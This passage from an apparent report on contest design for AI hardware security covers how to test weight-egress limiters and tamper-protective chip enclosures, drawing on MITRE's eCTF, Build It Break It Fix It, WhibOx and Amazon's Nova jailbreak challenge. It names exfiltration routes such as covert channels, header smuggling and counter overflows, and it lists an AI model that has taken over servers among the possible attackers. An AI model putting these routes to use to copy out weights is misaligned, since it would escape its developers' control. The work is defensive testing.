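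At 100 kB per second, a thief would need about 116 days to take a 1 TB model, and few contests could run that long. Organisers therefore have to assume that a device that keeps to its cap for three days would do so for four months. Some faults would make this assumption false. If a limiter counts bytes in a 32-bit counter, the counter overflows after 4.3 GB, or about 12 hours at the full rate, so a three-day run would show whether the overflow lets the device exceed its cap. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds overflows only after about 50 days, so the same run would miss any fault this causes. Breakers could find that fault in the source code, if they have it, and could demonstrate it if the rules let them start a run with the counter close to its maximum.

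### The test rig and the random file

An official run has four steps:

1. The organisers generate a 40 GB file from a physical source of random noise, on a computer with no connection to either side. They divide it into blocks of 1 MB and compute a digest of each, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes.
2. They wipe the receiver, let the breakers install their own software on it, and only then copy the file to the servers behind the limiter.
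3. For 72 hours by the organisers' clock, the breakers run whatever they like on the servers.
4. The organisers disconnect the receiver and count the blocks whose digests match. If there are at least 27,217, the breakers have a break.

The organisers need their own clock because a limiter whose clock runs 10% fast will let out 10% too much data while its records show it staying within the limit.

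The file has to be random so that breakers can't score a break just by compressing it. Language-model compression can shrink chatbot conversations to 9% of their size, so breakers who had to deliver that kind of text could get 288 GB of it through a limiter that was working perfectly. A file of n random bits, however, has 2^n equally likely versions, and fewer than 2^(n − k + 1) messages are at least k bits shorter, so any compression method can save k or more bits on less than a fraction 2^(1 − k) of files. The chance of saving even ten bytes is below one in 10^23.

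Generating the "random" numbers with software would reintroduce the problem, because a program can expand a short starting number, the seed, into gigabytes of data that look random. Breakers who found the seed on the servers could send out those few bytes and recreate the whole file at the receiver.

Real model weights would make a worse test file than noise. They can be compressed, as research on theft has shown. A successful breaker would get a valuable model if the weights were secret, and breakers could load a copy onto the receiver in advance if they were public. A limiter that only counts bytes also treats weights and noise the same way, so the organisers would learn nothing extra from using real weights.

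Breakers also need some way to operate the servers, which can ruin the test if it bypasses the limiter. A video link that shows them the servers' screens might carry 1 megabit per second, or 125 kB per second, which is more than the limiter allows. Organisers could route this connection through the limiter, so that its traffic counts towards the cap. Otherwise, they could have the breakers load their programs in advance, or work in a room behind the limiter and leave their devices outside.

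### The 5% margin

The margin allows for small measurement errors, such as data still in transit when the run starts or stops, but leaves little room for a burst allowance. If the builder's claim includes a 1 GB burst, a device that works as claimed could let out 26.9 GB, so the organisers should add the burst to the cap before they add the 5%.

To cross the line, breakers need a leak of about 5 kB per second on top of full use of the permitted rate. Headers, which hold addresses and other delivery information, take up roughly 5% of the bytes in ordinary network packets. If the limiter counts headers, a breaker who fills the cap with ordinary packets delivers only about 24.6 GB of the file and needs a leak of 10 kB per second instead of 5. If the limiter doesn't count headers, breakers can try to hide data in them. The specification has to state whether headers count before anyone starts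 building.

Organisers can look for smaller leaks by doing a second run with the permitted port unplugged. If even one intact block reaches the receiver, there must be another way out. A covert channel of just 4 bytes per second would deliver a block within 72 hours. Such a channel would take about 8,000 years to carry 1 TB, so it shouldn't count as a break of this claim, but the builder would want to know whether somebody could make it faster. The second run would miss channels that depend on permitted traffic, such as one that encodes data in the gaps between packets.

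At 105 kB per second, the theft still takes 110 days instead of 116, so the organisers should publish how much data arrived as well as whether the attack counted as a break.

### Calibration and the service test

Before the contest, organisers should check that the rig can detect a break. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a limiter is strong or the receiver is losing data. They can test this by running a cable around the limiter that carries a known amount of data. If the permitted rate is fully used, a leak of 10 kB per second should bring the receiver's total to about 28.5 GB, excluding headers, and the judges should declare a break. A leak of 2 kB per second should bring the total to 26.4 GB, which isn't a break. Without the added cable, the total should never exceed 25.9 GB.

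MITRE does something similar in its eCTF, a student contest on small physical devices. According to MITRE's *Glossary*, the organisers supply a reference design that does everything the specification requires but makes no attempt at security. Teams can earn points by attacking this design before they hand in their own, according to MITRE's *Schedule* and *About the eCTF*. The exercise is presumably meant to teach students, but if nobody could break the undefended design, that would also suggest a faulty set-up.

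The rig must also run the service test on the same unit, and with the same settings, that the breakers face. In this example, the test might require that an ordinary sender gets 95 kB per second for an hour. MITRE's *Detailed Specifications* set a deadline for each operation, such as half a second for a device to list its files and three seconds to read one. According to its *Changelog* (2026), MITRE had to loosen some of these limits 13 days after releasing the 2026 rules because the limits hadn't allowed for the slowest case of erasing the device's memory. Organisers of a limiter contest could avoid this by first trying the service test on an ordinary device under its heaviest legitimate load.

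Breakers should also have to explain their attacks. MITRE's *Rules* require a description of each attack with enough detail for the defender to fix the flaw, and the organisers may take back points if a team doesn't supply one. In a limiter contest, judges could use the description to repeat the attack on a second unit, which would help them tell a flaw in the limiter from a fault in the rig.

The same method works for an interconnect limit, with the receiver on another group of chips. The rates are far higher, so the runs can be shorter. The limit that Lucid Computing recommends, 125 MB per second, allows 75 GB through in ten minutes. Such a run tests only whether the limit holds, not whether it is low enough.

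### Four levels of access

| What breakers get | Attacker this represents | What the test mostly measures |
|---|---|---|
| A network connection to the servers | An outsider who hasn't got in yet | How well the servers keep intruders out |
| Full control of the software behind the limiter | An intruder, insider or AI model that has taken over | Whether the cap holds after other defences fail |
| The same, plus design documents and source code | An attacker who has stolen or bought the design | Whether the cap depends on keeping the design secret |
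| All of the above, plus the device on a bench | The data centre's owner, or a thief inside the building | Whether the device withstands tools as well as software |

For an egress limiter, full control of the software is the lowest level worth testing, but organisers still need to say what "full" means. Thiergart and colleagues would allow only approved, signed programs on the machines that hold the weights, so a builder might object to breakers running their own programs. But they also warn in the same draft that current AI chips have no defence against an attacker who combines individually approved operations to get data out. A contest that confined breakers to approved programs would test the approval system as well as the limiter.

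Builders may be reluctant to share their designs, but MITRE requires it, partly "to discourage security-by-obscurity" and partly to speed up the attackers' work. Builders are not allowed to deliberately make their source code hard to read, though they can use tools that scramble the compiled program. Saving time is a good reason to require sharing in a short contest. A state could spend a year working out how a limiter functions, and starting with the documents helps breakers who have six weeks make up some of the difference. If builders won't share and the device goes unbroken, the sponsor should expect that result to partly reflect how long the device takes to reverse-engineer.

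The rules should also cover AI tools. MITRE lets teams use AI to write code but advises them not to rely on it, which makes sense for students who are there to learn. That reason doesn't apply to a contest meant to represent capable attackers.

"On a bench" can mean two things. Breakers might take apart a spare limiter to learn its weaknesses and then attack an untouched one through the servers, as a state could do with a product it had bought. Or they might open the limiter that protects the file, which only somebody inside the data centre can do. A company that protects its own weights can post guards to prevent this.

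#### When the owner is the adversary

Guards are no help if they work for the attacker, as they would if a data centre's owner set out to defeat a control on its own chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider this problem for flexHEG, their version of the sealed enclosure with a monitoring processor. They expect four kinds of adversary to behave quite differently:

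- A company under domestic regulation would cheat only if it could hide it. It would fear whistleblowers, so it would probably use a few trusted employees and tamper with a few devices that it could report as lost. Petrie and Aarne point out that Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests nevertheless involved dozens of employees.
- A state that secretly violates a treaty could put hundreds of specialists on the job. It might also have helped to design the device and left a weakness in it.
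- A state that openly breaks a treaty has nothing to hide and could use thousands of experts. It needs a method that works across its whole stock of chips.
- A thief who wants model weights might need to open only one device.

The organisers can't write one break rule for all chip enclosures, because a successful attack depends on the adversary's goals. If the adversary has to stay hidden, an attack that leaves obvious marks fails. A state that has openly left a treaty doesn't need to hide marks, but it might find an attack that ruins nine chips out of ten too expensive. A thief might be willing to ruin a hundred devices to read the secrets in one.

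### MITRE's contest as a model for physical attacks

MITRE's eCTF is a useful model for a contest in which breakers may handle the hardware. The 2026 contest was the 11th, according to MITRE (2025), and eCTF is open to school and university students. The next contest starts on 20 January 2027, when teams will begin work on secure start-up software for a drone (MITRE, *Embedded Capture the Flag*). MITRE published the 2026 rules on the day that contest began, so the 2027 details are probably still to come.

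In 2026, teams wrote software for a hardware security module, here a small device that stores files and releases them only to users with the right PIN and permissions. MITRE's *Attack Phase Flags and Scenarios* describes a chip manufacturer whose rival has bribed a technician. Breakers play the technician, and their access differs from device to device, so one contest can test several levels of access. They have the technician's own module and its PIN, and an engineer's module without the PIN. They can reach the module on the chip-making machine only by exchanging messages with it remotely.

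The builders' claims are just as specific. MITRE's *Security Requirements* amount to three: nobody can do anything with a file without permission, nobody can use a PIN-protected function without knowing the PIN, and no module accepts a file from an unauthorised source. The organisers leave testing these claims to the breakers. Five outcomes count as breaks, such as reading a secret chip design or getting the machine to accept a corrupted update. For one of them, the breaker must get a design file onto the technician's module and submit its digest as proof, much like the block digests in the limiter test. MITRE defines all five by what the attacker achieves, so a team that invents a new method still gets credit.

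MITRE also blocks shortcuts that would earn a flag without defeating a design. Breakers get the source code, but MITRE encrypts the finished programs that they load onto their boards so that they can't read the flags straight from the files. The attack boards have no debugging access either. A limiter contest similarly needs to keep breakers from getting a second copy of the random file from backups, log files or anywhere else.

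Three of MITRE's choices wouldn't suit a contest on AI hardware:

- Builders must use the standard board without modifying it. Breakers may alter their own hardware to help with an attack, but builders can't add a casing, a seal or a sensor. The contest tests how well software withstands physical attack, and a contest on enclosures would have to let builders change the hardware.
- A design may not permanently disable itself when it detects an attack. It may impose a delay of five seconds, which can continue after someone switches the power off and on. Self-disablement is the whole purpose of some enclosures for AI chips.
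- The boards are cheap. MITRE's *2026 eCTF Faculty Info Sheet* (2025) encourages teams to buy extra ones to practise on. Few teams could afford to practise on AI servers, so the sponsor would have to pay for the spares.

### Testing tamper-protective enclosures

One of the two main kinds of enclosure that Petrie and Aarne describe is tamper-evident, meaning it only shows that somebody has opened it. This is enough when inspectors can visit and nobody needs to stop misuse immediately. Designers could borrow from the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material.

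A tamper-responding enclosure detects an intrusion as it happens and responds. In one design, a fine conducting mesh runs through the walls, and a circuit constantly measures its electrical properties, which change if the mesh is cut or bent. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, or unusual temperatures and voltages, and a battery keeps the system running if someone cuts the power. The device protects secrets by erasing its data and keys, but to prevent later misuse of the chip, it has to destroy or permanently disable the chip before the attacker can disable the enclosure.

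Some designs fall in between. A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns tiny manufacturing differences, for instance in the mesh, into a secret key. The device never stores the key and instead measures the mesh each time it needs the key, so damage to the mesh destroys the key. A PUF needs no battery, but deriving the key might take seconds, while active sensors can react in roughly milliseconds, so a PUF alone might respond too slowly.

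#### Tamper evidence

A tamper-evident enclosure works only if somebody notices the evidence, so a contest to test one needs inspectors as well as builders and breakers. The organisers could put a random key inside each unit. Breakers try to read the key, then close the unit and return it. The organisers then mix the opened units with untouched ones and pass them to inspectors who don't know which are which. An attack counts as a break if the breakers submit the right key and the inspectors pass the unit. Organisers also have to count false alarms, because inspectors could catch every opened unit by rejecting all the units.

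Even a mediocre detection rate can be enough to catch large-scale tampering. Suppose inspectors examine a random 1% of a data centre's chips and recognise half of the tampered chips they examine. Each tampered chip then has a 0.5% chance of being discovered. An owner who tampers with one chip has a 99.5% chance of avoiding discovery, but for an owner who tampers with 1,000, that chance is 0.995^1000, or under 1%. Petrie and Aarne similarly argue that although attackers can apparently defeat cold-war seals, it would probably be hard to do so on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing. The same seals would be poor protection against a thief who needs only one device.

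The calculation assumes that each time a breaker opens a unit, there is an independent chance of detection. But a breaker who learns to open and close one unit without leaving a trace could do the same to all 1,000. The organisers should therefore give breakers enough units to practise on and record whether inspectors detect fewer of the opened units as the contest goes on.

#### Destructive attempts and spare units

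With a tamper-responding enclosure, a failed attack may destroy the unit, so the number of spares can decide the result. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a team with 20 units has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 10% for a team with one unit. The 20-unit team's chance would probably be higher than 88%, since people learn from their failures. A data centre's owner may have thousands of units, so a contest that allowed one per team would greatly understate what the owner could do.

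For each attempt, the organisers should record whether the unit survived, what the breakers got out of it, how long they took and what equipment they used. From these they can estimate the cost of each success. At a 10% success rate, an owner who wants 1,000 unrestricted chips would use up about 10,000 units. That might deter the owner, but a thief after one secret would need only about ten units.

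This estimate is badly needed. As of April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though somebody had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find it hard to say how much each additional device would cost the attacker. A contest would set an upper limit on that cost for the methods breakers used, though it wouldn't reproduce a state's resources.

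Organisers can save money by replacing the AI chip in most units with a heater that produces the same heat, which reaches 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200 chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) stresses that an enclosure for AI chips has to get rid of far more heat than existing enclosures do, without weakening its security boundary. Air cooling, for example, needs openings in that boundary. A builder who entered a sealed box with no realistic cooling would have an unfair advantage, so the service test should run the heater at full power for days.

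Organisers can also replace the self-destruct mechanism with a harmless substitute that records when it would have fired. This makes the contest safer and lets builders repair units for another attempt. Organisers would still need a few complete units with real chips to check that the real mechanism disables the chip in time.

The service test should also cover false triggers. Petrie and Aarne cite a training run at Meta on 16,000 chips that had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. Operators who have to replace parts this often can't use an enclosure that destroys its contents after a knock or a power cut. The organisers should also decide whether setting off the response on purpose counts as a break. A hostile state might do this to destroy a rival's chips, though a weight thief would gain nothing from it.

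Builders will need more time than MITRE's students get. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data-centre chips would take two to ten person-years. For a team of four, that is between six months and two and a half years.

The contest could lead to a real arrangement between states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that two rival blocs could each build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a reason to make the enclosures as strong as possible. Breakers would then play the part of the bloc that receives them.

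### How scope can make a test meaningless

Makers of server processors exclude some physical attacks from their security claims. In 2025, researchers reported that attackers with physical access could defeat confidential computing on current processors from several manufacturers. AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it planned no fix for one such attack because physical attacks of that kind fell outside its published threat model. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the latest research didn't change its earlier statement that such attacks were out of scope.

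Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly what this technology is supposed to protect against. Whether he is right depends on the customer. A company that runs its own processors in its own guarded building can accept the exclusion of physical attacks, but a customer who rents machines has to trust their owner. Intel notes that owners can prove which machines they control, and so which ones they physically protect. This helps a customer who trusts the owner, but not a treaty inspector who suspects the owner.

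A contest that adopted the manufacturers' scope could report, quite accurately, that nobody had broken a chip control, when nobody had been allowed to try the attack that mattered most. Smaller exclusions can have a similar effect on the limiter in the example:

| What the organisers exclude | Why they might | Who could still get past an "unbroken" limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the device | Spares are expensive | The data centre's owner, or an intruder with tools |
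| The servers' management ports | Another company makes them | A thief who sends the file through a port with no limiter |
| The limiter's software updates | The organisers supply the update system | Anyone who can get a false update accepted |
| Flaws added during manufacture | They are hard to stage | A state with influence over a supplier |
| Deceiving or bribing staff | It could harm real people | A thief who persuades an operator to raise the cap |

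MITRE sensibly bars attacks on its own tools and on its secure bootloader, the program that loads each design onto the board. Every team's design depends on them, so a flaw there wouldn't show which design was better. But in a limiter that a company installs, the bootloader is part of the product, and an attacker who controls it may control the cap. If organisers exclude the bootloader from the contest, the sponsor needs another way to test it.

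Organisers can reduce the damage by starting from the threat model. For each thing the attacker could do, they either let breakers do it or write down why not and who will test it instead. They should also record any out-of-scope attacks that breakers report. If three teams independently point to the management port, the sponsor has learned something important even though no team scored.

The scope should be final before builders start. MITRE reserves the right to change its rules at any time, and in February 2026, a month into the contest, it reworded the rule on self-disablement. It described the change as minor and recorded it in a public log. In a contest with large prizes, even a minor change could disallow a break or a defence that the rules had permitted.

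The sentence that reports the result should also state what the breakers were not allowed to do. A sponsor can use a statement such as "the limiter held its cap of 100 kB per second for 72 hours against eight teams that controlled the servers and had the source code, but could not open the device or use the management ports". "Nobody broke the limiter" is too vague because it leaves out how long the test ran and what access the teams had.

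## Ordering the phases and scoring both sides

Teams work on whatever earns points, so a flawed score can lead every entrant to build something the sponsor can't use. This happened in a 2022 contest on chip layouts at the International Symposium on Physical Design. Teams had to protect a layout against tampering and probing while keeping the chip fast, small and economical. Lower scores were better, and the organisers multiplied a design-quality score by two security scores. One security score measured how much sensitive circuitry an attacker could reach from above. Eslami, Perez and Pagliarini, who took part, report in *SALSy* (2023) that a single metal plate over the whole layout cut that score to zero. The total was then also zero, a perfect result, and four teams tied on it. Eslami and colleagues saw no practical merit in the plate.

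The equivalent in a limiter contest is a cut cable, which leaks nothing. The scoring has to exclude it, but it also mustn't let a device's speed make up for a leak.

### Build It, Break It, Fix It

The fullest record of a contest that scores both sides comes from Build It, Break It, Fix It, run by researchers at the University of Maryland. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2020) analyses three contests from 2015 and 2016, with 156 teams in all. Most contestants had just finished a series of online security courses, and they averaged nine or ten years of programming experience. In the first contest, builders had to make a tamper-proof log for an art gallery. In the second, they had to make a cash machine and a bank that communicate over a network the attacker controls, and in the third, a database with rules about who may read or change each entry.

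Each contest had three phases of about two weeks:

1. In the building phase, teams wrote a program to the published specification. A server tested every new version for correctness and speed and updated a public scoreboard.
2. In the breaking phase, teams received the source code of every program that had passed the compulsory tests. To report a flaw, they had to submit a test that demonstrated it.
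3. In the fixing phase, builders saw the reports against their own program and could repair it.

Software judged most of the reports. For an ordinary error, it ran the breaker's test on both the target and the organisers' reference program, and accepted the report only if the target alone failed. For a leak from the art gallery's log, breakers received an encrypted log without its key and had to state what was in it, much as breakers of a limiter have to deliver a random file.

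#### The formulas

Everything depends on a constant M, which the organisers set at 50. Builders earned M points for each compulsory test and M/2 for each optional feature. For each speed test they earned

M × (worst − v) / (worst − best)

where v is the team's own time, and "worst" and "best" are the slowest and fastest times of any team. The fastest program therefore earned 50 points and the slowest earned none.

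Builders then lost P points for every distinct flaw that breakers proved. P was M/2 (25 points) for a wrong output, M (50) for a crash caused by a memory error and 2M (100) for a security breach. If N teams found the same flaw, each earned P/N points.

Parker and colleagues illustrate the formulas with three teams that both build and break. S1 and S2 are security flaws and C1 is a wrong output:

| Team | Compulsory tests | Optional feature | Speed | Flaw proved against it | Builder's total | Flaws it found | Breaker's total |
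|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 0 | 50 (4 seconds) | S1, −100 | 200 | S2 | 100 |
| 2 | 250 | 25 | 40 (5 seconds) | C1, −25 | 290 | S1, shared | 50 |
| 3 | 250 | 0 | 0 (9 seconds) | S2, −100 | 150 | S1, shared, and C1 | 75 |

Teams 2 and 3 both found S1, but at first nobody knows that they reported the same flaw. When the breaking phase ends, Team 1 has lost 200 points and has 100 left, Team 2 has 100, and Team 3 has 125. Team 1 then submits a repair that stops both attacks. The judges confirm that it corrects only one thing, so the two reports must describe the same flaw. Team 1 gets 100 points back, and Teams 2 and 3 lose 50 each.

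Without the judges' check, a builder could rewrite half the program and claim that every report was about the same flaw. For example, two breakers attacking a limiter might hide data in different parts of a packet's header. If the builder stops both attacks by making the device count header bytes, the attacks used the same flaw. But if the repair also closes a management port, the judges should reject it and ask for two separate repairs.

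#### Where the fixing phase fell short

The method saved the organisers a lot of work. In the art gallery contest, 68 teams submitted 24,796 tests, and the software rejected 15,314 of them. The builders' 375 repairs then covered 2,252 of the remaining 9,482. The judges could check most repairs in a minute or two, and one full-time organiser and two part-time judges ran the whole event.

But this left about three quarters of the accepted reports unsorted. Many builders fixed nothing, probably because they had no chance of winning or had already done enough to pass their course. The organisers extended the prizes further down the ranking for the third contest, but this had no visible effect on how much teams fixed. In a sample of teams from that contest, 38% repaired every flaw and 38% repaired none. The builders' final scores therefore partly depended on whether they had bothered with the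 last phase. Parker and colleagues stopped using those scores to measure quality and looked instead at whether breakers had proved any security flaw.

They suggest borrowing a rule from a similar contest on GitHub, where builders kept losing points for as long as a flaw stayed open. The rule seems to have persuaded builders to fix their flaws. A limiter contest with eight breaking teams would also produce far fewer reports, so judges could group them without relying on the builders.

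### What went with secure building and successful breaking

In these contests, scoring programs on speed worked against security. Teams that wrote in C or C++, which are fast but leave the programmer to manage memory, scored 113 points more before the attacks than teams using similar but safer languages, such as Java or Go. Most of the gap came from the speed tests. Parker and colleagues also found that the C and C++ programs were about 11 times as likely to have a proven security flaw. That estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 2 to 50), but breakers proved security flaws in 17 of the 21 C and C++ programs. Teams lost 100 points for a security flaw, so the average C or C++ team could have one and still be ahead.

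In *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020) studied 94 of the contest's programs. They found that one team had switched off a library's built-in check against tampering and recorded that it did so to improve performance.

Among breaker teams, each extra member was associated with about 1.2 more security flaws found. Teams that had also built a qualifying program found about four more flaws than teams that hadn't, though the confidence interval runs from nearly zero to eight. Building probably teaches people where similar designs fail, but the teams weren't assigned at random, and a capable team is likely to be good at both building and breaking. Automated bug-finding tools gave no measurable advantage.

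Two early findings were no longer statistically significant once Parker and colleagues added data from the database contest. Ruef, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in a first paper also called *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, had data from 116 teams and two of the three problems. They had reported that shorter programs and knowing more programming languages were associated with better security. An organiser should therefore be careful about drawing lessons on good design from a single contest with six limiters.

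#### Why the builders erred

Votipka and colleagues spent six months classifying the flaws in their 94 programs. Breakers had submitted 866 successful or attempted exploits against them, and the researchers also searched for flaws themselves. They counted 182 distinct vulnerabilities:

| Kind of error | Example | Share of programs with at least one | Share of these flaws that breakers exploited |
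|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding or overlooking a security requirement | Protecting each log entry but not the order of the entries | 78% | 71% |
| Simple slip in a sound design | Checking a list of used codes but never adding to it | 21% | 97% |

Many of the builders in the first row didn't know they needed a particular protection. In 45% of programs, the team didn't try to meet some requirement that the specification left implicit. Neither programming experience nor having taken the security courses made a significant difference.

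A limiter's builders could make the same kind of mistake by writing a flawless byte counter without considering that the attacker can reach the clock it relies on. An organiser who wants to know whether builders anticipate such problems should leave the specification general, while one who mainly wants a good limiter should list every requirement.

The last column matters more for the scoring. An average of 27 teams looked at each program, yet breakers missed 42 of the 182 flaws, nearly all of them conceptual. Some were easy to see but laborious to exploit. One team left out tamper protection, but its file format happened to make most altered files unreadable, and nobody worked out an attack. Because breakers could score only with a working test, they had little reason to report such a flaw. A limiter contest should give at least a few points for a well-argued written report, even though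 judges will need time to assess it.

### Rewarding survival in the WhibOx contests

Build It, Break It, Fix It gives every design the same two weeks under attack and counts its flaws. WhibOx instead measures how long each design, a program containing a secret key, lasts before attackers extract the key. It tests white-box cryptography, which assumes that the attacker fully controls the computer the program runs on.

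In the first edition, a design earned one point for its first day unbroken, two for its second and so on, so that after n days it had

n(n + 1) / 2

points. The winner survived 28 days and scored 406, according to the WhibOx contest's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017). Once somebody breaks a design, its score falls back to zero as fast as it rose, but the builder is ranked by its peak. A breaker receives the design's score at the moment of the break, and only a breaker's single most valuable break counts.

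From the second edition on, efficient programs have earned points faster. Under the 2024 version of the WhibOx contest's *Competition Rules*, the score is

p × d², with p = log₂(2 / (time × size × memory))

where d is the number of days survived, and time, size and memory are fractions of the permitted maximum. A program at all three limits has p = 1. One that uses a tenth of each limit has p of about 11, so after ten days it has as many points as the first program would after 33. An organiser who copied this formula would be saying that an efficient limiter is as good as one that lasts over three times as long.

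Survival times have varied widely. Breakers defeated all 94 designs posted in 2017. In 2019, three designs were still unbroken at the end, according to results slides from the WhibOx contest (2019). The organisers then changed the target from encryption to digital signatures, which had been researched much less. None of the 97 designs posted in 2021 lasted longer than 35 hours, according to *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022). The winner of the WhibOx contest (2024) scored 224 points, so it lasted at most 15 days, since p can't be less than 1.

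A figure such as "28 days" is easy for a sponsor to understand, but it depends heavily on who was attacking and when. WhibOx designs are also exposed to attack for different lengths of time. The 2019 contest ran for 156 days, but many builders posted just before the submission deadline, which left breakers only 20 days to attack those designs. Because the score squares survival time, a design that survived from the first day would earn about 60 times the points of an equally efficient one that survived from the last, though both could be described as unbroken. For limiters, it would be fairer to release every device to the breakers on the same day.

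### Contests that penalise over-blocking

Amazon's Nova AI Challenge set five university teams to protect an AI coding assistant and five to attack it with automated chatbots. The attackers tried to get insecure code, or help with cyberattacks, out of the assistants. Each attacker held 200 conversations with each defender in every tournament. An assistant that refuses every request would resist every attack, so Sahai, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, describe a defender's score that includes usefulness:

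share of attacks resisted × (utility / 100)⁴

Utility is how well the assistant does on harmless requests, as a percentage of how well the original model did. The organisers capped it at 100, so teams couldn't gain points by making the assistant cleverer. The fourth power makes the penalty severe, as the first tournament showed:

| Place | Attacks resisted | Utility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1% | 100 | 90.1 |
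| 2 | 75.1% | 91.9 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 50.3% | 100 | 50.3 |
| 4 | 87.1% | 74.7 | 27.1 |
| 5 | 41.4% | 82.6 | 19.2 |

The fourth-placed team resisted almost as many attacks as the winner, but it made the model a quarter less useful, which cut the team's score by more than two thirds.

The organisers also had to keep defenders from recognising the harmless requests. After the second tournament, they began to disguise some of these requests with the attackers' tricks, and they accepted test questions from the attacking teams. Attackers have a good reason to contribute hard ones, because a defender that blocks anything suspicious will lose points.

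AI Village's *AI Cyber League*, a small competition run with Singapore Management University and another partner, mixes harmless messages with attacks. Each team runs a filter that controls which messages reach a chatbot, and tries to get forbidden requests past the other teams' filters. Most of the messages a filter receives are harmless. These come from 5,000 conversations of about 12 messages each, or some 60,000 messages over two hours. A filter that blocks too many of them has a high false-positive rate.

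A low error rate per message can still disrupt many conversations. A filter that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless messages, at random, would interrupt about 11% of 12-message conversations. Limiter judges should likewise count jobs that fail, for example because answers arrive late or incomplete, as well as lost packets.

### A service test for limiters

None of these contests would let a builder win with a safeguard that blocks all use, such as a cut cable. In Build It, Break It, Fix It, such a safeguard would fail the compulsory tests and never reach the breakers. WhibOx accepts a program only after checking that it gives correct results. The Nova challenge multiplies by utility, so a utility of zero means a score of zero.

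For a limiter, it makes more sense to require a minimum speed as a condition of entry. A coding assistant that is 90% as useful as before may still be worth having, but a data centre that needs 95 kB per second for its customers can't use a device that delivers only 80. Under Nova's formula, that device would keep half its score. There is also little reason to reward extra speed, since the cap leaves almost no room above the required rate.

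A device could pass a one-hour test at a steady 95 kB per second and still fail when many small messages arrive together, or delay each message by several seconds. The organisers should therefore replay recorded traffic from real services, including the busiest periods, and set limits for delay and lost data as well as for speed.

Builders will tune their devices to the test if they can. Even with its settings locked, a device might detect the test traffic and relax its checks. The organisers can reduce this risk by repeating the test at unannounced times, including straight after an attack run, though the repeats would use up time on the equipment. Breakers could also propose legitimate traffic that they expect a limiter to mishandle, as Nova's attackers did. The judges would have to reject any traffic that no real customer would send.

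### How teams could game the rules

#### Builders who hide the design or ship the bare minimum

WhibOx lets builders make their code as unreadable as they like, and in 2021 many did. Barbu and colleagues, some of whom were on the team that broke the most designs, found that working through each program by hand would have taken far too long. They used automated attacks that didn't require understanding the code, and with few exceptions these were enough. Obfuscation made the breakers' work more tedious, but no design lasted two days.

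Build It, Break It, Fix It bans deliberate obfuscation. Breakers can complain about a submission and organisers decide whether it violates the ban, though nobody complained in the art gallery contest. In a contest for limiters, MITRE's rule that builders share readable source code would also rule out obfuscation, but it would deter some companies with trade secrets. The sponsor has to decide whether those companies' entries are worth more than the thorough attack that readable source code allows.

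A builder who does only what the specification requires is less of a problem. Build It, Break It, Fix It rewards optional features to discourage this, but a limiter with fewer features has fewer places to attack. Votipka and colleagues found that programs that kept their security code in one place had about a third as many simple mistakes as programs that repeated it. However, builders may leave out something that every real installation needs, such as a way to update the software or replace a failed unit, and the sponsor may add it later without testing it. The organisers should make such functions compulsory, although this will make each device slower and more expensive to build.

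#### Breakers who attack only the weakest entry

A breaker who is paid per flaw will look for the worst design and keep attacking it. Parker and colleagues describe several rules to prevent this. Each team may submit only a fixed number of tests against any one program, sees the programs in random order, and must share the points for flaws that other teams also find. If eight teams find an obvious 100-point flaw, each gets 12.5 points.

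Limits on tests should account for the total points that each type of flaw can earn. In the art gallery contest, a team could submit up to ten ordinary errors per program, worth up to 250 points in total, but only two security flaws, worth 200. Ordinary errors dominated the breakers' scores, and the organisers halved the limit on ordinary errors for the next contest.

WhibOx scores breakers only on their most valuable break. In 2021, the team with the most breaks, 92, came third behind teams with 85 and 90 (WhibOx contest, 2021). This rule encourages teams to attack the hardest designs, but a team that has broken one of them has no reason to attack designs in the middle of the ranking.

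Neither approach guarantees that every design gets the same attention. In four rounds of Build It, Break It, Fix It, including an early one that Parker and colleagues left out, 57 of 142 programs had no break submitted against them. Nova avoids the problem by matching every attacker with every defender. This would be slow for limiters, since eight teams and six devices make 48 matches. At 72 hours each, they would occupy six test rigs for 24 days, or 48 days if every match includes a second run with the permitted port unplugged. Full matching is probably worth the time, because otherwise the sponsor can't compare the devices.

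#### Breakers who hold flaws back

WhibOx's rules reward breakers for waiting to submit a key. A design's value grows with the square of its age, so a key extracted on day 10 is worth 100 × p if the breaker submits it at once and 400 × p if held until day 20. Waiting carries little risk, because if a rival breaks the design on day 15, when it is worth 225 × p, a breaker who submits the same key an hour later still gets about 224 × p. There is no public evidence that anyone did this, but the incentive means a recorded survival time could be longer than the time it took to break the design.

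A limiter contest can avoid this by giving each flaw a fixed value and keeping all reports secret until the breaking phase ends. If there is a second round after the repairs, breakers might still save a flaw for it. To discourage this, the organisers could keep an untouched copy of each first-round device and pay only half for any second-round attack that also works on that copy. This would be unfair to a team that discovered the flaw late, but judges cannot tell whether a team found a flaw late or saved it.

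#### Breakers who inflate their findings

In the database contest, breakers found they could make an ordinary error look like a security flaw, which was worth four times as much, by steering the target into a different state from the reference program. Parker and colleagues noticed this only after the contest and reclassified the reports for their analysis. They suspect that breakers would have spent more time on real security flaws without this loophole.

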